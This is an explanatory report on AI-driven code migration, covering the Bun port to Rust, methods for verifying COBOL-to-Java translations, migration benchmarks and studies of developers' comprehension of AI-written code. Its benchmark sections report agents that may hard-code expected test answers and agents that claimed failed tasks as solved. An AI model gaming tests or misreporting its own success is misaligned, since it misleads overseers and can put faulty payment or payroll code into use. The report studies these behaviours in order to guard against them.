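| Reading some UTF-16 text | Ignored a stray last byte | Treated it as a fatal error | Bun crashed |
| Storing long filenames | Space for 8.4 million | Space for 270,272, because an agent left a placeholder value | Large projects hit the limit |
| Colouring terminal text | Handled colour codes before inserting package names | Handled them afterwards | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

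The filename limit also exposed an older mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version could have written past the end of a list without raising an error. Rust checks for this, so the rewritten program stopped.

### What has happened since July

Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, checked his copy in July and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, which had no stable release yet, and the names of 563 Rust source files. The port was therefore already running on a very large number of computers.

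Prisma, a database company, also moved early to the Rust version of Bun. It runs customers' programs on machines that it pauses when idle. Prisma found that after a pause, the old version of Bun kept counting dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. The Rust version handled the same test correctly.

The stable release came on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), Sumner and four colleagues report more than 2,900 fixed issues, but they count from version 1.3.0, so the total includes fixes made in Zig. The team had a Claude Code session continuously compare the new version's output with the output of version 1.3.14 and Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime that Bun is designed to replace. The old Bun was still useful as a reference months after the team had stopped developing it.

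Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with 202 more fixes. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) labels at least 13 of the problems as regressions in 1.4.0. Some network requests timed out too early, one common way of deleting a folder stopped working, and some downloads could lose their last part. The notes don't identify which regressions came from the port. Version 1.4 also added many features and changed the JavaScript engine, so these regressions can't simply be added to the earlier 19. They do show that many problems remained for other users to find, even after every test had passed and after months of use in Claude Code.

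The Zig code left the main version almost immediately. gu-log's *Bun Moving to Rust Should Not Have Become a Language War* (2026) reported on 16 May that Sumner had removed the remaining 1,290 Zig files. Anyone can still install version 1.3.14 or copy the old source code, and some people have done so. *Buz*, an experimental continuation of the Zig version, does not yet pass all of Bun's tests. Its maintainers warn that it has many known, unpatched vulnerabilities and should not be used in production. For now they accept only contributions made with AI assistance, because they want models to clean up the code before people spend time on it.

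The video downloader yt-dlp, which can use Bun to run JavaScript, decided not to support the rewritten version. yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026) set the newest supported version at 1.3.14, the last Zig release, and called the AI-led development "a future headache that we'd prefer to avoid". In August, yt-dlp still listed the same limit. Its maintainers were acting on distrust rather than on a bug they had found. Anyone who uses Bun with yt-dlp has to stay on 1.3.14 or earlier and miss the fixes made since.

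### Does anyone understand the new code?

Sumner says that to him and the team, the new code "feels very similar" to the old, and that anyone who understands the original Zig also understands the translated Rust. His example is a function that decides whether two names in a program may be merged. The Rust version has the same comments and the same conditions in the same order.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) called the result a million lines of unreviewed code. A commenter in the Tildes forum thread *Rewriting Bun in Rust* wrote that the merge "eliminates any human experience with the codebase". The commenter also complained that the merge made other contributors' unfinished changes useless, and that nobody had invited them to help test the new code before the switch.

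Some human experience with the code survived the rewrite, contrary to the claim that all of it is gone. Bun's files and functions largely kept their old structure, and Sumner, who designed them, stayed. In Naur's terms, he still had the theory of the program and could say where a change belonged. He also read many of the translated files next to the originals. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) makes a similar defence, citing the guide, the trial and the reviews as evidence of a careful procedure rather than a single careless prompt.

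Agents reviewed all of the code, and Sumner read some of it, though he doesn't say how much. The code is therefore unreviewed only if review means that a person read every line.

But Sumner's claim is too strong as well. In the assertion bug, someone who understood the Zig perfectly could misread the Rust. Nobody has tested how well the team understands the new code, for example by timing how long members take to find a fault in each version. Sumner also says little in his account about what his colleagues read during the eleven days. Contributors who knew Zig but not Rust certainly lost some understanding of the code, though Rust programmers new to Bun may find it easier to join.

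The Rust code will also become less similar to the Zig original. Sumner chose a close translation partly so that the team could maintain it, but plans to move gradually towards more typical Rust. The team will keep its understanding only if people follow those changes, which is harder if agents make most of them. The team was already relying on AI before the port, as Willison noted in April, so even the Zig version was not written entirely by people.

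In his best objection, Kelley asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch mistakes in a million new lines. Part of the answer is that the Rust compiler catches some memory errors that no test had covered. The tests also only had to show that the new version still did what the old one did, which is easier than proving Bun free of bugs. Even so, they missed at least 19 regressions. Kelley is right that the tests could not justify complete confidence, but they were good enough for the rewrite to produce a version that Claude Code could use every day.

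### What a typical COBOL owner would lack

Gergely says repeating the Bun port would take a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. A bank or benefits agency could probably find the money, but would have more trouble finding the engineer and the tests. The person who designed a 40-year-old payment system has usually retired, and any tests it has may cover only the most recent changes.

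Bun's tests also had clear answers. Bun is supposed to behave like Node.js, which has public documentation and its own tests, so when the team was unsure what Bun should do, it could often look up the answer. A pension program has no equivalent system to check against, and the correct amount may depend on a law, a court ruling and an old decision that nobody wrote down.

Zig and Rust are also more alike than COBOL and Java. Zig and Rust both give programmers close control over memory, and Bun's functions could keep roughly the same shape. A COBOL program depends on fixed record layouts, decimal arithmetic and scripts that run overnight, and much of this lies outside the code an agent would translate. A bug could go unnoticed in a matching line even between languages as similar as Zig and Rust, so a COBOL port will probably contain more hidden bugs.

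Finding the remaining mistakes would be riskier for a bank than it was for Bun. Programmers tried the canary version of Bun knowing that it might break, and many of its faults were annoying rather than serious. They could also go back by installing the old version, since Bun does not keep its users' business records. A bank can try new code on a few accounts first, but a customer who receives the wrong interest payment did not agree to test the code. By then the error is also in the bank's records, and reinstalling the old code would not correct it.

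Having a working old system to compare with the new one helped the Bun team a great deal, and a COBOL owner has one too. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, calls such a reference an oracle and argues that it should not make the Bun port seem less impressive. An organization with few tests could build some by recording its old system's inputs and outputs, provided it can find all the places where data enters and leaves.

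## How can an organization tell whether the new code does what the old code did?

Suppose a bank records the inputs and outputs of the COBOL program that pays monthly interest on its savings accounts, and an AI model then translates the program into Java. The rate is 3.75 percent a year, so the program multiplies each balance by 0.0375 and divides by 12. A balance of $1,234.56 earns $3.858. The old program stores the result in a field with two decimal places, and COBOL cuts off the remaining digits unless the programmer specified ROUNDED, so the customer receives $3.85. The Java version rounds to the nearest cent and pays $3.86.

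Whether the recordings reveal the fault depends on which balances they contain:

| Balance | Exact interest | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,234.56 | $3.858 | $3.85 | $3.86 |
| $1,600.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $1,000.00 | $3.125 | $3.12 | $3.13 |
| $500.00 | $1.5625 | $1.56 | $1.56 |

A tester who chose $1,600 because it makes the arithmetic easy would approve the translation. The two programs give different results whenever the exact interest ends in a fraction of half a cent or more, which happens for half of all possible balances. If the bank has two million accounts with evenly spread balances, the new program overpays a million customers by one cent each month, which costs the bank $120,000 a year. Those customers are unlikely to complain. In a loan program, the same fault would overcharge a million borrowers.

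Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs and side effects for the same inputs. Side effects include the records a program changes and the payments it sends. Inputs include the date, the stored data and any file an earlier job left.

For the interest formula alone, a computer could compare the two programs on every balance up to $1 million, about 100 million balances, in seconds. But if the result also depended on 20 account types, 1,000 possible rates and 15,000 opening dates, there would be 3 × 10^16 combinations. At 100 million comparisons a second, checking them all would take almost ten years. Organizations therefore have to test a selection of inputs or find a way to reason about all of them at once.

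### Recording what the old system does

The simplest method is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody needs to know why the old program does what it does, so the method suits an organization that has lost its specifications.

Real data is usually better for this than invented data. A test on ten balances picked at random from the bank's accounts would miss the rounding fault only about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10). Faults in rare cases are much harder to find. If one account in 50,000 falls under a special rule, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has an 82 percent chance of containing no such accounts. The team can search for them, but only if somebody knows the rule exists.

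Recording works best for batch jobs. Cognition (2026), which sells coding agents, says these make up 30 to 50 percent of COBOL migrations. A batch job always gives the same output for the same input, so an agent can keep revising its translation until its outputs match the recorded ones. Systems that serve customers live are harder, because their business logic is spread between the program and a database that has been changing for decades. Cognition says these systems have no clean input-output pairs to test against, and in April 2026 it considered them too hard for agents to migrate on their own. It has little reason to exaggerate the limits of a product it sells. Models have improved since then, but a better model would still have no recordings to test against.

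The team also has to decide what counts as a match. Because mainframe records have fixed positions, a field that is one byte short can make the next program reject the whole file, even if every amount is right. The safest comparison is therefore byte by byte. But some differences are harmless, such as the time printed on a report, and the team has to write rules to ignore them. Each of these rules can hide a fault. A rule that ignores one-cent differences, which might seem sensible in a system that does a lot of rounding, would hide the interest fault. Comparing the total interest paid to all customers would still reveal it, because the totals would be $10,000 apart.

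If coding agents repair the new program until it passes the recorded tests, they may fit the code to those tests, and could even store the expected answers in it. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark from a company that evaluates AI models, has a separate checker that gives a score of zero to any submission that stores expected answers or secretly runs the original program. An organization can protect itself more simply by hiding some of its recordings from the agents and using them for the final check.

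### Generating tests with symbolic execution

Recorded data contains only what has already happened. Symbolic execution can find inputs that send a program down paths the recordings miss. The software treats an account balance, for example, as an unknown, *x*, instead of a particular number, and follows the code. When it reaches a line such as "if the balance is over $10,000", it follows two paths, one where *x* is above 10,000 and one where it isn't. A program called a solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions along a path. If a rule applies only to accounts over $10,000 that customers opened before 1987, the solver can produce a balance of $10,000.01 and an opening date in 1986, even if no one remembers the rule.

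In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this method to improve translations from COBOL to C. They had no open-source symbolic execution software for COBOL, so they used GnuCOBOL, a compiler that turns COBOL into C by fixed rules. Symbolic execution of this C code produced test inputs, and a language model suggested more. They then ran the original program on all these inputs to record the correct outputs.

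A language model had meanwhile written its own C translation. When the translation failed a test, the model received the input, the translation's output and the correct output, and had up to three rounds to repair the code. Before the last round, software cut each failing input down to the smallest one that still failed, a technique called delta debugging. In one case, the translation read only the first of two numbers it was supposed to read. It could still give the right answer for "10 2", because the computer's memory happened to hold a suitable leftover value. The shortened input "1" made the cause much easier to see.

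They tried this on 319 small COBOL programs with four language models. For the final evaluation, they made about 500 new tests per program by altering its sample input, for example shuffling characters, changing spaces, or cutting the text short and adding unprintable characters. Direct translations passed 29 to 39 percent of these tests on average, depending on the model, and translations made with the full method passed 58 to 72 percent.

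Tests from symbolic execution helped more than tests written by a language model. Translations repaired using only the model's tests passed 49 to 55 percent, compared with 59 to 66 percent for those repaired using only the symbolic ones. Yet both sets ran about the same share of the programs' lines, between 85 and 88 percent. Teams often report this share, called coverage, as a measure of how good their tests are, but it only shows which lines ran, not whether the tests would detect a wrong result. For example, the single test on a balance of $1,600 covers every line of the interest calculation.

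Some of the errors came from differences between COBOL and C that a reviewer could easily overlook. One COBOL loop was written to start its counter at 1 and count down until the counter equalled 1. COBOL checks this condition before the first pass, so the loop never ran, but the C version ran it once. Another program expected a digit, then any single character, then another digit. The C version looked for two numbers with a space between them, so an input such as "3,5" would work in the old program but fail in the new one.

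No translation passed all 500 tests, but this is weak evidence about current models. The four models in the study are small or old (one is GPT-4o-mini, from 2024), and many of the tests contain garbled text that a bank's nightly file would rarely include. However, real COBOL systems are probably harder to translate than the programs in the study, half of which had 32 lines or fewer. Real systems are far larger and depend on files, databases and one another.

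Size is also the main weakness of symbolic execution. Every "if" can double the number of paths, and every pass through a loop can add more. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has about a billion paths. Entin and colleagues had to set time limits even for their tiny programs, and the software produced tests for 292 of the 319. On a mainframe, someone would also have to write stand-ins for the database and every other system the program calls.

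A test can also reach a path without finding a fault there. The interest calculation has only one path, and any balance satisfies its conditions. The solver could well choose a balance of zero, for which both programs calculate zero interest.

### Proving that the two programs agree

The solver could instead look for a balance on which the two programs give different results. If the balance is *b* cents, the exact interest is *b*/320 cents. The old program pays ⌊*b*/320⌋ cents, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and the new one pays ⌊(*b* + 160)/320⌋ cents. The smallest *b* for which these differ is 160, a balance of $1.60, on which the old program pays nothing and the new one pays a cent.

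If someone corrects the Java code so that it also rounds down, the two formulas become identical and no such balance exists. This proves that the two versions of this calculation are equivalent for every balance, including those no customer has ever had.

Loops make proofs harder, because the program may repeat them any number of times. The usual solution is to find a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For a program that adds up payments, the statement might be that the old and new running totals are equal after every record. If the totals are equal before a record and both programs add the same amount, the totals will be equal after it, so they stay equal however long the file is. Finding the right statement used to take an expert.

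Language models can now do much of the work of proving that new code does what the old code did. *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia et al., 2024) describes using models to translate programs into specialized languages and to write proofs that the results were equivalent. A model might write a false proof, but separate software checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

Models have since become much better at writing proofs. Vals AI's running record of its results, *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, includes a test of whether AI can write mathematical proofs that a computer accepts. When the test came out, the best general-purpose model solved 36 percent of the problems. Four systems solved every problem on a later version. In another trial, ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents designed a faster algorithm for finding shortest paths and proved it correct within 15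 hours, using the proof-checking language Lean.

Writing the proof may therefore no longer be the main difficulty. The team also needs an exact mathematical description of what both programs do, including the behavior of COBOL, Java, the file system, the database and the transaction software. An error in that description can make the proof worthless. If the team wrongly describes COBOL as rounding to the nearest cent, for instance, the proof-checking software will accept a proof that the faulty Java program is equivalent to the old one. The description also has to account for compiler settings, which can change how a COBOL program treats numbers that are too large for their fields.

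Proof is most useful for small, critical calculations that depend on little else, such as interest, tax or pension formulas. A bank could prove that the new code matches the old for those calculations and test the rest of the system.

### Running both systems on live work

In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same live work. The organization compares the results but uses only the old system's. Customers supply the inputs, so the organization doesn't have to guess which ones matter.

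In a small example from Willison (2026), *8 posts tagged “vibe-porting”*, the software company Reco used AI to rewrite JSONata, a data query language, in the programming language Go. The first working version took seven hours and $400 of model use, with JSONata's existing tests as a guide. Reco then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they behaved the same. Checking the code therefore took much longer than writing it, even though JSONata came with good tests.

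A bank needs more preparation to run the old and new systems side by side. Both have to start with the same data, and the new one must not send real payments or letters. If two customers withdraw money from a joint account at almost the same moment, both systems have to process the withdrawals in the same order, or they may charge an overdraft fee to different people. The team also has to decide whether the new system will keep its own balances from day to day or copy the old system's balances each night. Copying keeps one error from causing hundreds of later mismatches, but it also hides errors that build up over time.

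#### What a clean run proves

If a parallel run finds no mismatches, simple statistics give a limit on how often the two systems could still disagree. Suppose they disagree on a fraction *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no mismatch in *N* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*.

After *N* cases with no mismatches, the organization can be 95 percent confident that the mismatch rate is below about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would produce no mismatches in *N* cases less than one time in twenty. If a bank compares one month's interest on two million accounts and finds no mismatches, the limit is about 1.5 in a million, or three accounts a month.

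This is a strong result, but it applies only to the kinds of case that occurred during the run. The limit can be very different for each kind, as in this invented example:

| Kind of case | Matching cases in the run | Upper limit on mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly interest | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% |
| Accounts closed during the month | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Accounts of customers who have died | 300 | 1% |
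| Year-end tax statements | 0 | None |

Running both systems from March to May doesn't test year-end jobs, however many transactions match. The same is true of any other event that doesn't occur during the run, such as a leap day, a change in the interest rate, or recovery after a power failure. The organization can test some of these cases by running both systems again on last December's inputs, with the test machine's clock set to 31 December, but only if it has kept those inputs and the data as they stood at the time.

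The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and they usually aren't. If all two million accounts have the same interest rate, they go through the same few lines of code, so the run is closer to a few tests repeated many times than to two million separate ones. The true limit could be much higher than 3/*N*. It is better to count the different situations in the run, such as combinations of account type, rate and event, than the transactions.

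Whenever the team fixes a mismatch by changing the new program, the earlier matches strictly apply only to the previous version, so the count of matches starts again at zero. A team whose agents fix something every night could finish a three-month run with only one night's evidence for the final version. The team can solve this by saving each day's inputs and running them all again after the last change.

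Parallel runs are expensive because the organization pays for two systems and for people to investigate the differences. It may want to keep the old system working for a while anyway, so that it can go back to it.

### How accurate AI translations are

Vals AI has measured how well AI models can rewrite an entire working program in another language without help or internet access. Hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. In one part of the benchmark, models translate 30 open-source command-line programs into four other languages each, which makes 120 migrations with about 100 to 400 tests apiece. In the other part, they translate ten COBOL programs into Java, including some that Vals AI built to resemble business systems.

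As of October 2026, the best model on version 1.0 of the benchmark was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed 69.83 percent of the hidden tests. Its average migration took more than three hours and cost $46.

Complete success was much rarer. Vals AI discusses it for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and older models, but not for the two models that now have the highest scores. Among the models it discusses, only Claude Fable 5 completely reproduced any of the command-line programs, in 6 of the 120 migrations. GPT-6 Astra passed more tests on average (67.5 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for Fable 5) and passed at least half of them in 89 migrations, but it never passed them all. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will produce a program that needs no repair.

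The COBOL programs count for a quarter of Vals AI's overall score, so a model's COBOL score is four times its overall score minus three times its command-line score. This works out to about 70 percent for nine of the ten best models and about 40 percent for Fable 5. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had already scored 70.0 percent when the benchmark was released, and the same calculation gives 70 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model.

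Models of such different strength are unlikely to be equally good at translating COBOL, so something in the benchmark probably kept nearly all of them from scoring higher. With ten programs, a score of 70 could mean that models did almost perfectly on seven and failed on three, perhaps because the instructions or expected outputs for those three were faulty.

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which has revised tests and uses different software to run the models. The same models do much better on it:

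| Model | Version 1.0, command line | Version 1.0, COBOL (calculated) | Version 1.0, overall | Version 1.1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | about 70% | 69.83% | 86.88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.5% | about 70% | 66.65% | 81.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | about 68% | 67.74% | 80.58% |

Both the tests and the software changed, so the figures don't show which change had the larger effect. But the models were the same, so version 1.0 must have made them look worse than they were. A bank can have the same problem when the outputs of its old and new code differ, because the mistake may be in the test.

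Even on version 1.1, the best model fails about one test in eight on its first attempt, without seeing the tests. A real team would show the agents the failures and let them try again, as Sumner did with Bun, so the benchmark is a better guide to how much repair a translation needs than to how good the finished system will be.

Coding agents have more trouble reproducing the behavior of larger programs. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which also hides its tests, found in February that four agents passed an average of 91.3 percent of tests on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines but only 15.3 percent on those with more than 50,000. The Bun port three months later shows that agents can succeed with a large program, but those agents had newer models, an expert supervisor and unlimited use of the tests. An organization with a large system and few tests faces conditions closer to those in *RepoMod-Bench*.

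#### When the agent thinks it has finished

Coding agents normally report whether they have succeeded, but *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) found that these reports are unreliable. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes work for Factory, which sells a coding agent. In April 2026, the company published the results of 12 combinations of models and agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages, nearly half of them in COBOL. The combinations solved between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks. In 97 percent of the failures, the agent treated the task as solved.

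Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this partly to how COBOL programs fail. When a Java program fails, it often stops and reports the line where the error occurred, so the agent can fix it and try again. A COBOL program with a wrong field definition may run to the end and print a plausible report. In one payroll task, an agent's program deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. It still passed 24 of its 29 tests, and the agent saw no sign of a problem.

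That program passed 83 percent of its tests but took $150 too much from people's pay. A program can therefore pass most of its tests and still be unusable, depending on which tests fail.

Legacy-Bench's pass rates are out of date because the models it tested are now several generations old. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from October 2026, introduces a newer COBOL test. According to its Japanese version, *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), the test checks whether a model can move an existing program to another language while preserving its behaviour. OpenAI's newest models mostly pass it, as Smith reported. Newer agents probably make fewer silent mistakes, but an agent that misunderstands a rule will tend to write tests with the same misunderstanding. The old system's outputs avoid this problem because the agent did not write the program that produced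 them.

### Old faults and unreadable code

All these methods treat the old program as correct. Suppose the bank's contracts require it to round interest to the nearest cent. Then the COBOL program has been underpaying half the customers every month, and the Java version is right. Comparing the two programs reveals the difference, but somebody has to read the contracts to find out which one is wrong. If nobody does, the team will change the Java program to match the COBOL, and the underpayments will continue.

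The opposite case, in which both programs make the same mistake, is worse because comparing their outputs won't reveal it. If both apply a pension rule that a court struck down ten years ago, every output will match. Bun's agents similarly copied an old mistake from the Zig code.

When a team finds an old fault, it is usually better to reproduce it in the new program and correct it later as a separate change. Otherwise every parallel run will contain thousands of expected mismatches, and people will have to search among them for the unexpected ones. If reproducing the fault isn't acceptable, for example because it is costing customers money, the team can instead keep a list of approved differences, with a reason and a name for each.

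The new program can also produce the same results as the old one but run too slowly to replace it. If the old job finishes by 4 a.m. and the new one takes until noon, bank branches will open without up-to-date balances. The team has to test speed separately, on a full day's data.

New code can do what the old code did and still be hard to understand. Entin and colleagues used the C code that GnuCOBOL generates from COBOL as their standard of correct behaviour, so it scored 100 percent by definition. But GnuCOBOL turned a simple COBOL program, which a person could write in about 20 lines of C, into 283 lines plus two supporting files. Twelve computer science students rated the readability of GnuCOBOL's output at 1.34 out of 5. They rated the language models' translations between 3.78 and 4.05, close to the 4.35 they gave code written by people.

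Readable code was no more likely to be correct. Among the language models' translations, those that passed the fewest tests were about as readable as those that passed the most, according to a language model acting as judge. A reviewer who approves a translation because it is easy to follow may be approving one that fails most of its tests.

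## Do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

Code can be easy to read but hard to change safely. A maintainer raising the retirement age in a pension program may understand every line she reads and still miss a second place where the program uses the old value. Code that nobody can change safely adds to an organization's comprehension debt. The word "debt" comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because the team saves time at first but works more slowly later.

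### Different meanings of the debt

Writers use "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" for several problems, sometimes interchangeably. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026) applies the first term to a whole system, comparing how much code exists with how much of it any human understands. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding.

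Other researchers define the debt in terms of individual developers. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, define individual cognitive debt as understanding a system too poorly to do a specific task. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, describe comprehension debt as the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and what they understand. Some researchers instead use the term for a decline in people's skills or mental effort. Kosmyna and colleagues, for example, used "cognitive debt" this way in a study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

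These can change independently. If a bank's only expert on overdraft charges retires, the bank's debt in Osmani's sense grows, although nobody has become a worse programmer. A colleague who has never seen the overdraft code has a large debt for the task of changing it, even while the expert still works at the bank.

The experiments so far have tested individuals, usually within an hour or two of writing the code. They can show whether a person understands a piece of code or has learned a new tool, but not how much of a bank's software its staff understand.

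### Finding planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested whether people understand code they produced with AI. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. They had three small tasks, each requiring a single method: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer.

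Each participant wrote one method without AI and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition, so that an easy task or tiredness would not favour one condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and working with AI, because people who expected questions about the code might have studied it more closely than usual.

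Participants revised each method until it passed the researchers' tests. An experimenter then planted four faults in the method, for example by changing a plus to a minus, reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it or using AI. For the third job, they searched a ready-made solution they had never seen, which contained five faults.

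| | Written without AI | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found faults that people said they recognized from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants were about 20 percent faster and found about 11 percent more faults in code they had written themselves. The absolute differences are small, with participants finding 3.5 of the four faults instead of 3.2 and finishing half a minute sooner.

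Oertel and colleagues combined these two differences into one measure, the time per fault found, rather than testing each separately. They used a statistical model to adjust for the job, the order and each participant's experience and skill. People needed 21.7 percent less time per fault in code they had written themselves. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 38 percent, so the true effect could be negligible or quite large.

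Having worked on the code at all had a much clearer benefit. Participants needed 52.3 percent less time per fault in code they had written with AI than in unseen code (p < 0.001). Measured by adjusted times, working with the chat saved them more than four-fifths as much time as writing a method themselves.

The chat also saved more time than people lost to weaker understanding. Programming took 14.5 minutes on average with the chat and almost 25 minutes without it. At half a minute per search, a person could search the AI-assisted code about 20 times before using up the ten minutes saved. But this comparison leaves out the faults people missed, and one such fault in an interest calculation could cost a bank far more than ten minutes of a programmer's time.

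#### Heavy reliance on the chat

Participants who relied most on the chat understood their code least. Oertel and colleagues measured how many lines of the final method came from the AI and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts. Time per fault rose with each measure, and especially steeply when both were high. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it can't show that copying was the cause, since people who found the task difficult may have copied more.

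Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

People judged their own understanding fairly well, in that higher self-ratings tended to go with less time per fault. Yet when 33 people rated the two methods they had just produced, one with AI and one without, 18 gave both the same score, 12 said they understood the one written without AI better, and three said they understood the one written with AI better.

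#### Small tasks and a modest model

A single method is short enough to work out from scratch. Participants found two-thirds of the faults in code they had never seen, in about four minutes. Nobody could do that with a million-line payment system, so any understanding lost while the code was being written would be harder to recover. Some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task.

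Participants also searched for faults soon after writing the code, when they could still remember much of it. Someone who maintains a program three years after writing it will have forgotten most of the lines. The advantage of having written the code may fade by then, or it may last if writing it also taught the person why the code works that way.

The researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open AI model, which they ran on their own machines with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the description of the grading job, the model failed on its first attempt in all ten trials, so people often had to find and correct its mistakes. Five participants said their own programming errors later helped them guess where to look for faults.

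Current models would almost certainly get such small jobs right the first time, which would give people less reason to read the code. The models might also write code closer to what a programmer expects, which would make it easier to follow. Oertel and colleagues consider both effects possible, so it isn't clear whether a better model would widen or narrow the gap.

### Learning a library and changing an existing program

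In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. They randomly divided 52 developers into two groups and had them complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as waiting for data while a timer runs. One group had an AI chat based on GPT-4o that could produce complete solutions, and the other had only the instructions and web search.

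Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010), and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had more practice with errors, having run into a median of three during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic programme, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

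The quiz tested skill with Trio, so a developer could do badly on it and still know what her own program did. She could also understand Trio well and fail to understand a program somebody else wrote.

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied tasks closer to ordinary maintenance work. They gave 15 graduate students a 3,818-line sports web application and had them add one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, the students answered questions about the application, such as which function to check for a particular bug or what would happen if someone removed a block of code.

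Copilot cut the time for the first part of the job by about half and raised the average number of tests the students passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Their comprehension scores were 52 percent without Copilot and 48 percent with it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 of 15 on comprehension.

All students worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the time they used Copilot. That familiarity should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss of understanding.

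Alakmeh and colleagues used a larger application, with 234 files for the user interface and 13 for the server. Their 21 student participants had to replace calls to an outside user-management service with the company's own system. For the first task, adding user registration, some could use ChatGPT and the others only ordinary web resources. For the second task, adding a login, nobody had any outside help.

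After each task, participants sketched how the parts of the application fitted together and answered questions about the code. Oertel and colleagues reported no major difference in comprehension between the groups with and without AI. But Alakmeh and colleagues found large differences between individuals. Some planned and made the changes themselves, and understood them well. Others planned the changes but relied on AI to make them, and still understood the main ideas. Others let AI direct the work, and they finished quickly with its help but struggled without it and understood little.

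### When an agent edits the files

A person using a coding agent can finish a task without copying or typing any code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that could give only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

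Banning AI for the comparison group might not have worked. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The limited chatbot reduced that temptation, but it meant that Balepur and colleagues compared two ways of using AI rather than comparing AI use with no AI use.

The students then answered questions about their own code. They could not look at it, except for snippets that some of the questions included:

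| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if someone changed this? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing between two snippets would be right 50 percent of the time, so agent users were only slightly better than chance at recognizing their own code. That may matter little in practice, because maintainers can look the code up. The weaker answers about purpose are more worrying, because an auditor needs to know what the code is for. But both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

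Next, all students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with code that met more of the original requirements, which raised their scores by an estimated 18 percentage points, but their weaker comprehension lowered their scores by about 20 points. These estimates come from a statistical model, and the researchers did not vary the two causes separately. If the estimates are right, a manager who checks only whether staff can make the next small change could miss a loss of understanding.

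*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, with 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers. Each participant had up to 75 minutes for one programming task with any AI tools they liked, and up to 75 minutes for another without AI. One task was to add features such as a high-score list to a 113-line Snake game. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but correctly answered 87.5 percent of questions about the resulting code, compared with 100 percent without AI.

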